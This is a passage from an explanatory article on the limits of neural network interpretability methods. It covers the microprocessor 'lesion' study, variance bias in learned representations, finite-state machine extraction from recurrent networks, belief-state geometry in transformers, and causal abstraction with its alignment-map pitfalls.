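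Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns over time, a number they chose by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. They compared these patterns with 25 known signals inside the chip. One pattern closely followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory, and two others followed its clock signals. The analysis had found signals that the chip needs, but it gave almost no indication of how the chip processes information.

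A third method infers which regions influence one another by testing whether past activity in one helps predict activity in another. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

### What critics would have done differently

Jonas and Kording describe their work as a check on the naive use of these methods. In the best-known reply, *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, published a month later, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues argue that the problem began before the analysis. They object that ten seconds of a game nobody is playing hardly counts as behaviour. They argue that even a full recording of a played game would not have helped, because Jonas and Kording had no hypothesis about what the chip needed to do and so no way to choose among countless patterns. An engineer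 who wanted to copy the machine would first list what the game must keep track of, such as the positions of objects, the score and the responses to the joystick, before asking how the chip does this.

This approach would probably explain the game better than the chip. The score and positions belong to the program, and the same transistors could run a spreadsheet. Studying the game might lead a researcher to the right variables in memory without revealing the chip's cycle of reading and decoding instructions. But Krakauer and colleagues are right that it helps to know what to look for. Jonas and Kording similarly say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. Kantamneni and Tegmark had this advantage when they looked for the clock algorithm in language models.

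In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster proposes starting with a computer's parts. A researcher who sets the voltages on one transistor and measures the result will soon learn what a transistor does. Testing a handful of connected transistors the same way reveals logic gates. A gate with two inputs needs only four tests, and if its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, it is an AND gate. The researcher can then test larger circuits such as adders. Combined with the wiring diagram, the results might give a description that would satisfy an engineer. Benster is less sure this approach would work on the brain, because nobody knows what its modules are or whether it has such a hierarchy.

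In artificial networks, the first step of this plan is trivial because researchers know the formula of every neuron and can set any activation. They don't have a list of modules, however, and a neuron with thousands of continuous inputs has no short table of cases, so the later steps are hard. The Anthropic team came closest to such a table when it checked its features on all 10,000 two-digit additions, but this covers only one narrow task.

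Benster also doubts that lesions work the same way in brains and chips. A broken transistor tends to crash a program or have no effect. In a study of young zebrafish, destroying small groups of neurons that were active during swimming had varied and often subtle effects. The fish swam more often after losing one area thought to be important for swimming. GPT-2 resembles the fish more than the chip in this respect, since removing a neuron with a striking firing pattern barely changed its predictions. The all-or-nothing results from the chip therefore don't carry over directly to neural networks, although there is still a risk of mistaking a general-purpose part for a specialised one.

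### An easy question and a hard one

Lindsay (2022) argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that artificial networks are good for testing neuroscience's methods, because they roughly resemble biological ones and researchers can observe and manipulate every part. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) provides a test of this kind with the small network that learned an easy and a hard yes-or-no question.

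The network takes 32 bits as input and computes the answers to two questions. The easy one is whether a particular bit is 1. The hard one is whether an odd number of four other bits are 1. The remaining 27 bits are noise. Each answer has its own output neuron, which takes a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, so the two answers play equivalent roles in that layer. Even so, the easy answer accounts for over 50% of the layer's variance and the hard one for about 5%.

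Variance measures how widely activations spread around their average. Suppose a layer has two neurons that output 3e + h and 3e − h, where e is the answer to an easy question and h is the answer to a hard one, each +1 for yes and −1 for no.

| e | h | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | −4 | −6 | 2 |
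| −1 | −1 | −4 | −2 | −6 | −2 |

Each neuron has an average of 0 and a variance of (16 + 4 + 4 + 16) / 4 = 10, so the total variance across the two neurons is 20. Someone who knew only e would guess (3, 3) or (−3, −3) and be off by 1 on each neuron. That leaves a total variance of 2, so e explains 18 of the 20, or 90%, and the hard answer explains the other 10%.

Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most, in descending order. In this example, the first is the diagonal on which both neurons rise together, and it follows e. The second is the diagonal on which one rises as the other falls, and it follows h. Researchers often plot only the top one or two components because a space with hundreds of dimensions can't be drawn. A plot of the first component here would show two clusters, one for each easy answer, and would not show the hard question at all. The next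 layer could still recover h from the difference between the two neurons' activations as reliably as it recovers e from their sum.

The trained network behaved much like this. Its first two principal components formed two clusters that matched the answer to the easy question. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It beat chance on the hard question only when they kept at least four. Training on additional easy questions pushed the answer to the hard question into later components.

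They also confirmed that the network uses both directions. Shifting the activations along one answer's direction flipped that answer for every input and left the other answer unchanged, except when the shift was extremely large. The hard answer needed a smaller shift than the easy one. In the two-neuron example, flipping h means changing each neuron by 2, compared with 6 for e. The output can therefore be especially sensitive to a direction with little variance.

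Lampinen and colleagues note that this is a problem for sparse autoencoders, because training rewards them for reproducing whatever varies most. Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained autoencoder explained 85% of the variance, but even an autoencoder that does this well could entirely miss a feature that accounts for 5%, even if the model depended on it.

### Several codes for one function

Learning order explains part of the bias. A linear decoder could recover the easy answer from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, and the network learned it almost at once in training. The easy answer's share of the variance kept growing while the network learned the hard question. Training on the hard question first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

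The other part of the explanation is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. The simplest example is XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A weighted sum with a cut-off can't compute XOR, just as it can't compute the colour of an Othello disc, so the network needs intermediate neurons. It could have one neuron for "at least one input is true" (OR) and one for "both are true" (AND), and subtract the second from the first. Or it could have one for "only the first is true" and one for "only the second is true", and add them.

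| Inputs | OR | AND | OR minus AND | Only first | Only second | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two networks always give the same answer, but their codes are not equivalent. The OR/AND code is the same for inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), while the other code is the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each loses a distinction that the other keeps, so no function can translate between them. Networks have much less choice in how they encode a linear feature such as "the first input is true". They may store it at different scales or in different directions, but a linear formula converts one version into another.

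The hard question about four bits has even more possible codes, and a network can use several of them at once. To account for this, Lampinen and colleagues measured the variance explained by every pattern of the four relevant bits, not just by the final answer. The gap in explained variance between the easy and hard questions remained, but it vanished when they also trained the network on the hard question first.

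### Networks that look alike and networks that compute alike

Having several codes also distorts comparisons between networks. Representational similarity analysis, which is popular in neuroscience, compares two systems without matching up their neurons. It measures the distance between the representations of every pair of inputs in each system, then correlates the two lists of distances. One example uses the two XOR networks and a third network that copies its two inputs without computing XOR.

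| Pair of inputs | OR/AND network | Only-first/only-second network | Copying network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pair that differs in one input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 and 1, 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 0, 1 and 1, 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The two XOR networks have a correlation of −0.79 with each other, and each has a correlation of −0.32 with the copying network. By this measure, each XOR network is more similar to the copying network, which doesn't compute XOR, than to the other XOR network.

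Lampinen and colleagues found the same thing in trained networks. Two networks that both computed hard features could be less similar to each other than either was to a network that computed only easy ones. A network trained on both easy and hard features closely resembled one trained only on the easy features, but hardly resembled one trained only on the hard features. Measuring similarity by the angle between representations instead of the distance gave qualitatively similar results.

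Assuming that weak signals belong to hard features does not reliably correct for the bias, because there are too many exceptions. Features present in only 10% of the training examples also accounted for less of the networks' variance than equally easy features present in half of them. In one set of image experiments, standard convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, as expected for the easiest feature, but residual networks represented shape most strongly, even though they had learned it most slowly. Some combinations of training settings also produced a slight bias towards hard features in the simple networks.

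These experiments concern the representations that training tends to produce. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) worked out which representations are possible. It studied networks with two layers of weights and no activation function, because they are simple enough to analyze exactly. Suppose such a network has one hidden neuron, with weights of 1 before and after it. Changing these weights to 10 and 0.1 makes the hidden activation ten times as large but leaves every output the same. With many hidden neurons, similar changes can stretch and distort the representation in almost any way. Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant, while the network still output each item's correct place in a hierarchy.

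Conversely, two networks with the same hidden layer but different output weights have identical representations and give different answers. Similar representations therefore don't imply similar functions, or vice versa.

Solutions with the smallest possible weights are much less flexible. The training data completely determine how similar the representations of any two inputs are, and the only remaining freedom is to rotate or reflect the whole arrangement. Braun and colleagues call such representations task-specific. Noise in the weights forces a network to use one. If both weights in the one-neuron example are too high by 0.01, an input of 1 gives an error of about 0.02 with weights of 1 and 1, but about 0.10 with weights of 10 and 0.1. Noise in the inputs doesn't force this, because its effect on the output depends only on the overall function and not on how the two layers combine to produce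 it. Simulations of nonlinear networks supported these conclusions.

This result partly restores the case for comparing networks' representations. If two systems must tolerate imprecise weights, similarities between their representations may reflect that shared constraint as well as a shared task. But the theory describes which solutions exist regardless of training method, so it does not show how often ordinary training produces an arbitrary representation like the elephant.

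### Computing on encrypted bits

In their later paper, Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as a more extreme example of the separation between what a system computes and what its internal states look like. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, and decrypting it with the key gives the answer that the original data would have given.

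A toy version of a scheme that van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010 encrypts single bits. The secret key is an odd number, here 101. To encrypt a bit, one adds it to a random multiple of 101 and a small random even number. To decrypt it, one divides by 101 and looks at the remainder, which is odd if the bit was 1 and even if it was 0.

| Bit | Encryption | Stored number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 101 + 4 + 1 | 308 |
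| 0 | 4 × 101 + 6 + 0 | 410 |
| 1 | 5 × 101 + 2 + 1 | 508 |
| 0 | 7 × 101 + 2 + 0 | 709 |

Adding two stored numbers computes XOR, and multiplying them computes AND. For the first two rows, 308 + 410 = 718, which leaves a remainder of 11. That is odd, so the result is 1, as it should be for 1 XOR 0. The product is 126,280, which leaves a remainder of 30. That is even, so the result is 0, as it should be for 1 AND 0. The computer doing this arithmetic needs neither the key nor the original bits. With a constant 1, XOR and AND are enough to build any logical circuit, so a long enough chain of these steps could run a whole program. (The remainders grow along the way, and the toy fails once one of them reaches 101. Practical schemes use far larger numbers and other ways of controlling this growth.)

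A researcher who recorded these numbers without knowing the scheme would struggle to decode the bits. The same bit is stored as a different number each time, and the bits alternate as the stored numbers increase, so no single cut-off separates the 1s from the 0s. The size of a change doesn't show whether the bit has changed either, since adding 101 to a stored number leaves its bit the same, while adding 1 flips it. A failed linear probe would not be evidence that the bits were missing, because a more flexible probe could decode them if it learned something equivalent to the key.

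Lampinen and colleagues use this worst case to argue that a system can compute reliably and systematically without any simple format for the features it uses. They don't claim that neural networks encrypt their information. They add that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, and that similar computational demands may push brains and trained networks towards simpler formats.

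Researchers often find similar representations in different systems, which gives some reason for optimism. Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations. Efficiency and learning may restrict which representations can develop, in which case the similarity is evidence about how the systems work. Or the easiest features may dominate in every system, whether or not they matter most.

### What representations can still establish

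Lampinen and colleagues do not advise giving up on representations. The easy feature in their network was simple to find, and it did determine one of the network's answers. The network trained on both questions resembled the easy-only network because they shared part of their computation. A strong signal that passes a causal test therefore supports a conclusion about that signal, but not the conclusion that the rest of the activity is unimportant. Lampinen and colleagues worry about a "streetlight effect", in which a field studies the features that are easiest to detect and neglects others that matter just as much.

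A different similarity measure is unlikely to solve this. A measure that ignored variance would give equal weight to every faint pattern, and most of those are irrelevant. For example, the network with two questions has only two output neurons, so only two dimensions of its last hidden layer affect its answers.

Lampinen and colleagues mainly recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, then checking whether the known representations account for all of it. In the two-question network, this would immediately reveal that a representation had been missed, because the prominent easy direction has no influence on the hard answers and something else in the layer must produce them. The recommendation is close to the advice Krakauer and colleagues gave about the processor. It depends on being able to list what the system does, which Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge is much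 harder for natural systems because their inputs and outputs are far richer.

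## Recurrent networks read as finite-state machines

A processor moves from one discrete state to another at each clock tick. Since about 1990, researchers have tried to describe recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, in the same way. They often know the correct finite-state machine in advance and can check their findings against it.

### Parity with two states and with one neuron

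A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. Its only memory is the state it is in. The machine for parity, which checks whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s, needs two states.

| Current state | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even | even | odd |
| Odd | odd | even |

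The machine starts in "even" and accepts a string if it ends there. On 1011 it moves to odd, odd, even and odd, so it rejects the string. The strings a machine accepts form its language, and a language is regular if some finite-state machine recognises it.

A recurrent network also updates its memory with each symbol, but its memory is a list of activations. A single neuron can compute parity if it has a different weight for each symbol, as in some networks of the early 1990s. For example, its activation h can start at 0.5 and become tanh(3h) after a 0 and tanh(−3h) after a 1. On 1011, h becomes −0.905, −0.991, 0.995 and then −0.995. A 0 keeps the sign of h and a 1 flips it, so reading positive as even and negative as odd gives the machine in the table.

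These states are also stable, because tanh pulls h back towards 0.995 or −0.995 after a small error. With weights of 0.5 and −0.5, h would still have the right sign in theory, but it would at least halve with every symbol. After twenty symbols it would be less than a millionth from zero, so a tiny error could flip its sign.

### Dividing the activations into regions

The extraction method of the early 1990s works the same way on networks with more neurons. A researcher runs the network on many strings, records its activations after each symbol, and divides the activation space into regions with a grid or a clustering algorithm. Each region becomes a state. The researcher then starts the network from an example activation in each region, feeds it each possible symbol, and records which region the next activation falls in. Finally, a standard algorithm merges redundant states.

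In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen raised two objections to this method. The first is that closeness is the wrong test for whether two lists of activations represent the same state. In the theory of finite-state machines, they do so only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input, and two nearly identical lists can lead to different outputs.

One of Kolen's examples is a system whose state is a number between 0 and 1. At each step, the number doubles and loses its whole part, so 0.8 becomes 1.6 and then 0.6. The output is A in the lowest third of that range, B in the middle third and C in the highest. Two starting points that differ by 0.001 give the same outputs for seven steps and then diverge.

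| Step | First point | Second point | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | A and A |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.816 | C and C |
| 7 | 0.400 | 0.528 | B and B |
| 8 | 0.800 | 0.056 | C and A |

Using smaller regions hardly helps, because the gap doubles at every step, so regions a thousand times smaller would delay the split by only about ten steps. Kolen describes a recurrent network with three neurons that behaves similarly. He started it from 1,000 points within 0.01 of a common centre, and after 17 steps some runs produced one output and some the other. An extracted machine would have several possible next states for the same state and input, so it would look random even though the network follows a fixed rule.

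Kolen does not report how often networks trained on a language behave like this, so the example is more a warning about the method than evidence that published machines were wrong.

### A dot on a turning wheel

The second objection is that the observer's choice of regions can create the complexity the observer reports. Kolen imagines a white dot on a spinning wheel. At regular intervals, someone writes r if the dot is in the right half and l if it is in the left half.

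Suppose the wheel turns 54 degrees between observations and the dot starts at 10 degrees, with the right half running from 0 to 180. The dot is then at 10, 64, 118 and 172 degrees (rrrr), then at 226, 280 and 334 (lll), and so on. After three turns it is back at 10 degrees, and the record repeats:

rrrrlll rrrllll rrrlll

Each turn of the wheel gives a run of r's and a run of l's, and Kolen calls the pair a sentence. The two runs differ in length by at most one. A slower wheel gives longer sentences with the same property, so a large collection of wheels at different speeds gives sentences of every length.

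No finite-state machine recognises this collection. A machine with 100 states must reach the same state after at least two of the 101 runs of r's with lengths 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 202. If those two lengths are 10 and 40, a machine that accepts ten r's followed by ten l's must also wrongly accept forty r's followed by ten l's. The collection is a context-free language, which means a grammar can generate it with rules that replace a symbol regardless of its neighbours. Here the rules replace S with rSl, rl, rll or rrl. Starting from S, they can give rSl, then rrSll, then rrrlll. A machine can recognise such a language if it has a stack, a pile of symbols from which it can remove only the top one. It adds a symbol for each r and removes one for each l.

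Now let the observer divide the same wheel into three equal regions, r, c and l. The dot's positions have not changed, but the record becomes:

rrrccll rrcclll rrccll

At every speed, the three runs in a sentence still differ in length by at most one. A stack is no longer enough, because comparing the c's with the r's uses up the count needed to check the l's. The language is context-sensitive, a more complex class in which a rule may depend on a symbol's neighbours. Drawing another line on the wheel seems to have moved it into this class.

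This argument depends on pooling many wheels, because the single wheel above repeats after 20 observations, and a machine with 20 states could produce its record under either division. The argument also applies less directly to a network that accepts or rejects strings. The network's own output sets the line between acceptance and rejection, so an observer can choose only the regions within each side.

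### When the machine is exact

Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, start from that line, with one region of activations where the network accepts and another where it rejects. They split a region whenever a symbol sends some of its points to one region and the rest to another, and repeat until no region needs splitting. If the process stops, the regions become the states of a machine, each with exactly one next state for each symbol, and they prove that this machine matches the network on strings of any length. The parity neuron's two regions need no splitting. If the network's language is not regular, the splitting never ends.

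On a computer, they had to approximate the activations with a grid, so they ran the analysis at two resolutions and checked whether the machine kept growing. They trained networks with two neurons on the Tomita languages, a standard benchmark of seven simple regular languages over two symbols. These are the results for four networks, all of which had learned their training strings.

| Language | States in the smallest known machine | States found, 200 × 200 grid | States found, 500 × 500 grid |
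|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (only 1s) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 (repetitions of 10) | 3 | 341 | 881 |
| 5 (even numbers of 0s and of 1s) | 4 | 21 | 7 |
| 7 (up to four alternating runs) | 5 | 264 | 806 |

The second and seventh networks were apparently not finite-state machines, even after 10,000 rounds of training. Blair and Pollack call their evidence for this strong, but not a formal proof. The training sets were small, and a network can fit a few examples of a regular language with a non-regular rule.

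The network for the fourth language, strings without three 0s in a row, changed from one kind to the other during training. After 371 rounds it classified its training strings correctly, but the analysis produced machines with up to 2,564 states. After one more round, which changed the weights by only 0.004 in total, the analysis stopped at the correct four states. A high score on the training strings therefore could not show which kind of network it was.

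Blair and Pollack also cite a proof by Casey (1996) that if a network implements a finite-state machine robustly, so that small disturbances do not change the network's behaviour, the region method will find that machine at a fine enough resolution. Otherwise the extracted machine is an approximation, which may be accurate on short strings and fail on long ones. Kolen accepts extraction without reservation in one case, when the engineer wants the machine as the final product and will throw the network away.

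Every network on a real computer is trivially a finite-state machine because its numbers have finite precision, as *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) notes. A hundred 16-bit activations allow up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰ states, though, so the useful question is whether a small machine describes the network. The paper also proves properties of machines extracted from recurrent networks, but states that the proofs apply to the networks themselves only under additional conditions.

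### Questioning the network and merging its states

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, defined states by the network's outputs. They used L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns a finite-state machine by testing whether particular strings belong to a language. L* treats two beginnings as different states only if it finds an ending for which the network accepts one completed string and rejects the other. For parity, the empty string and 1 are different states because the network accepts only one of them. The empty string and 11 are the same state because adding the same ending to both always gives the same output. This is the definition of a state that Kolen asked for, applied to as many endings as the algorithm has time to try.

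L* also needs a way to check each machine it proposes. Weiss and colleagues compared the proposed machine with a coarse division of the network's activations into regions. If the two classified a string differently, the researchers ran the network on it. The result either exposed an error in the proposed machine or showed which region to split.

For networks trained on the seven Tomita languages, this method recovered the correct machine in under two seconds each. On harder languages, with three symbols and smallest machines of ten states, the extracted machines matched the networks on at least 99.8% of random strings, including strings of 1,000 symbols. The older grid method often produced more than 60,000 states on these networks and had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

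Extraction can expose a network's errors even when it fails to produce an accurate machine. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Running L* soon revealed that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The extraction never converged, and a proposed machine with 134 states did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small machine could represent what this network had learned.

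Balanced parentheses are not a regular language, for the same reason that the wheel's sentences are not. The machines extracted from a network trained on them were a series of approximations to the network. Each was right up to some depth of nesting, and each correction extended that depth by one level, up to eight. Weiss and colleagues do not claim that a machine is equivalent to the network even when it passes every check.

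Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, extract an automaton from an RNN using only a fixed set of strings. They start with a tree that has one state for each prefix of the strings. Then they merge two states if the network gives the same answer for both and its activations for them point in nearly the same direction (a cosine above 0.99). Merging creates loops, which let the automaton process strings outside the original set.

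They extracted machines from 300 strings of length 10 and tested them on 1,000 other strings of up to 50 symbols. The machines for the first six Tomita languages matched the networks perfectly. Those for the seventh averaged 99.62% and were fully correct in three of five runs, while a clustering method scored 57.35% on that language. Kolen's first objection applies to merging activations by direction, since similar activations may lead to different later behavior, but the longer test strings would expose many of the resulting errors.

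### Training that produces stable states

Some researchers avoided the objection by building networks with discrete states. Zeng and colleagues (1993) replaced the smooth activation function with a step function, and Das and Mozer (1994) made the network cluster its activations during training. Kolen was unimpressed by the first approach because a step function restricts the activations to the corners of a hypercube, as in a digital circuit. Tamkin and colleagues similarly use codebooks to impose discrete codes on a transformer.

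Ordinary training can have a similar effect. Large weights push tanh towards +1 or −1, so the activations gather near the corners and the pattern of their signs serves as the state. Merrill and Tsilivis found that correctly extracting the state machine took far fewer strings after 20 rounds of training than after 2, although the network's accuracy was 100% at both points. They suggest growing weights as one explanation but call it speculative.

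*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) studied such merging in a recurrent network that learned parity. All 103,460 pairs of activation lists that merged during training gave the same outputs for every possible continuation of the input, so the merged states satisfy the strict definition and are not just close together. Once enough pairs have merged, the network becomes a finite-state machine, and what it learned from short strings holds for strings of any length.

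State-space models, a newer recurrent design, can represent finite-state machines exactly. They update their state by multiplying it by a matrix, which in some versions depends on the input. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) gives a method that assigns each machine state a direction perpendicular to all the others. For parity, even is (1, 0) and odd is (0, 1). An input of 0 leaves this vector unchanged, and an input of 1 swaps its two entries. The method doesn't show what these models learn in training.

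### Three hidden states, endless beliefs

Transformers have no running state, but at each position they can store a summary of the sequence so far. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on hidden Markov models, random sources that move between a few hidden states and print letters as they go. Because the states are hidden, the best possible predictor has to keep a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given the letters so far. After each letter x, the belief η becomes

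η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of printing x and moving from one given state to another. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so the division makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a source has three states, one for each of the letters A, B and C. At each step, it prints its current state's letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.075. It then stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two states with probability 0.05.

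| Letters so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| AA | 0.878 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| AB | 0.352 | 0.554 | 0.094 |
| AAB | 0.509 | 0.410 | 0.082 |

The source has three states, but a good predictor of it needs continuous numbers because its belief about the current state keeps taking new values. If a researcher reduced each belief to its most likely state, A and AA would both be in state 1. But a B would then lead to state 2 after A and back to state 1 after AA, which is the kind of split that Kolen described.

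The possible beliefs for Mess3, a source of this kind, form a fractal when plotted in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to look for this shape in the 64 numbers of the transformer's residual stream, and found it. When they shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the shape collapsed to a point. Another source, which prints two random bits and then their XOR, has only 36 possible beliefs. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between these beliefs well (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-letter predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The transformer therefore represented histories differently when they led to the same prediction for the next letter but different predictions for later ones. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses these beliefs.

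Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested this on the same Mess3 network, and the probe with the most accurate triangle failed completely. Moving the activations along its directions hardly changed the network's predictions. They explain this with the weight that regression gives to each principal component of the activations:

weight = covariance with the belief / (variance + penalty)

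Ordinary regression doesn't penalize large weights. A component with variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with the target gets a weight of 0.5, while one with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001 gets a weight of 10, even if the network doesn't use it. A penalty of 0.01 cuts the second weight to about 0.1 and barely changes the first. In the Mess3 network, one direction with almost no variance accounted for 91.5% of the probe's squared weight.

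When the probe's penalty was chosen for its effect in interventions, the triangle of beliefs it recovered was visibly distorted, but moving the activations along the probe's directions changed the predictions mostly as the theory required. The network therefore uses something like the belief, although the probe that read the belief most accurately had different directions. For Mess3, however, the belief and the next-letter probabilities are linear functions of each other, so neither a linear probe nor this intervention can show which of the two the network represents.

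Untrained networks further complicate this interpretation. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sources with four hidden states and grouped the transformers' activations into four clusters. He then measured the mismatch between the transitions among clusters and the true transitions among hidden states, which is zero for a perfect copy.

| How clearly letters reveal the state | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled labels |
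|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easiest case, the machine looks convincing, but training contributes almost nothing to it, because the latest letters reveal most of the state and even random layers preserve those letters. Training made a clear difference only in the middle row. Probes for the belief did about as well on untrained networks as on trained ones. Interventions gave better evidence in the first two cases. Replacing an activation with the average for one state moved the output towards that state's letters, while using the average for a wrong state did not.

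Large language models seem to form such beliefs without training on the source. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them designed for the study. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Writing a different belief into the last ten positions moved the language models' predictions towards those it implied, while writing in a random belief did not produce those predictions. For two of the four families of sources, the activations held more information about the belief than the next-letter probabilities could supply. Balcells and colleagues chose sources the language models could predict well, and leave open whether this extra information affects predictions beyond the next letter.

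Defining a state by what can follow it also works for models whose internal states nobody has mapped. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) points out that this definition underlies the compression and distinction tests that Vafa and colleagues ran on Othello-GPT.

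## One algorithm matched to trained and untrained networks

Researchers extract a finite-state machine by looking for states in a network. They can also start with an algorithm for a task and test whether a network runs it. The main theory behind such tests is causal abstraction. Under this theory, an algorithm describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part of the network. This standard is stricter than decoding, but Sutter and colleagues proved that networks can meet it far too easily when researchers are free to choose what counts as the matching part.

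### The same change in an algorithm and in a network

The usual test case is the question whether (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). The answer is yes if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. Psychologists use a version with pictures to find out whether children and animals can compare relations as well as objects. Sutter and colleagues considered three algorithms for it:

- "Both equalities" works out whether x₁ = x₂ and whether x₃ = x₄, then compares the two results.
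- "Left equality" works out whether x₁ = x₂, then does everything else in one step.
- "First argument" keeps a copy of x₁, then does everything else in one step.

All three always give the right answer, so a network's answers alone can't show which one it uses. Interventions might. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build a small network for this task by hand. In a simplified version, each input is 0 or 1 and the hidden layer has four neurons:

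ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄), ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The first two neurons both output 0 if x₁ = x₂, and otherwise one of them outputs 1. The other two do the same for x₃ and x₄. The rest of the network adds up the outputs of each pair and outputs yes if the totals are equal.

In an interchange intervention, a researcher copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another, makes the corresponding change in the algorithm and compares the network's answer with the algorithm's. Suppose the main input is (1, 1, 0, 1), for which the answer is no, and the researcher copies the values of the first two neurons from a run on a second input.

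| Second input | "Both equalities" predicts | "First argument" predicts | Network answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1, 1) | yes | yes | yes |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | no | yes | no |

In the top row, the correct answer for each input on its own is no, but the swap produces a yes, so the neurons can't simply have carried over the second input's answer. The bottom row distinguishes between the algorithms because the second input has a different x₁ but an equal first pair, and the network responds only to the equality.

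Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. It is 100% for the "both equalities" swap and 50% for the "first argument" swap. Guessing would also give about 50%, because there are two possible answers.

### Translating activations before the swap

In a trained network, an algorithm's variables rarely have their own neurons. Let a and b be the totals of the two pairs in the example, and suppose one neuron holds a + b and another holds a − b. Changing either neuron would then change both totals. An alignment map translates the activations into new variables, here a and b, so the researcher can change one total without changing the other. After replacing one, the researcher translates the result back into activations and runs the rest of the network. If a = 0 and b = 1, the neurons hold 1 and −1. Replacing a with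 1 and translating back gives 2 and 0. The map has to be reversible, because otherwise translating there and back would change the activations even without a replacement.

Researchers usually train the map. In distributed alignment search, which Geiger introduced with other collaborators, training adjusts the map until the network and the algorithm give the same answers after swaps. They used linear maps, in effect rotations of the activation space. In a network trained on the equality task, they found no group of individual neurons that matched each comparison, but the "both equalities" algorithm did match after a rotation.

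Most later work also uses linear maps, in keeping with the linear representation hypothesis. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the maps to be linear, and Sutter and colleagues asked what happens without that restriction.

### When the map does the computing

A circuit from Geiger and colleagues' paper shows the danger. One unit, d, compares x₁ with x₂, but nothing in the circuit uses the result. Another unit, y, computes the whole answer directly from the four inputs, and the output copies it. Both units hold +1 for true and −1 for false.

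The answer y is true when the two comparisons agree, so it equals their product. Multiplying y by the first comparison, d, therefore gives the second. Mapping (d, y) to (d, d × y) produces what look like the two variables of "both equalities". For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), d is +1 and y is −1, which map to (+1, −1). Replacing the first value with −1 gives (−1, −1). Mapping back sets y to (−1) × (−1) = +1, so the circuit outputs yes, matching the algorithm's prediction.

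Every other swap works too, and the accuracy is 100%. Yet the map, not this circuit, combines the two comparisons, by multiplying them when it translates back. A linear map could not do this multiplication, for the same reason that a linear probe can't read the colour of an Othello disc from "mine" and "yours".

Sutter and colleagues proved that a suitable map exists for practically any network and any algorithm that solves the same task. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

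1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This holds for texts and digital images.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible answer.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
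5. The network solves the task.

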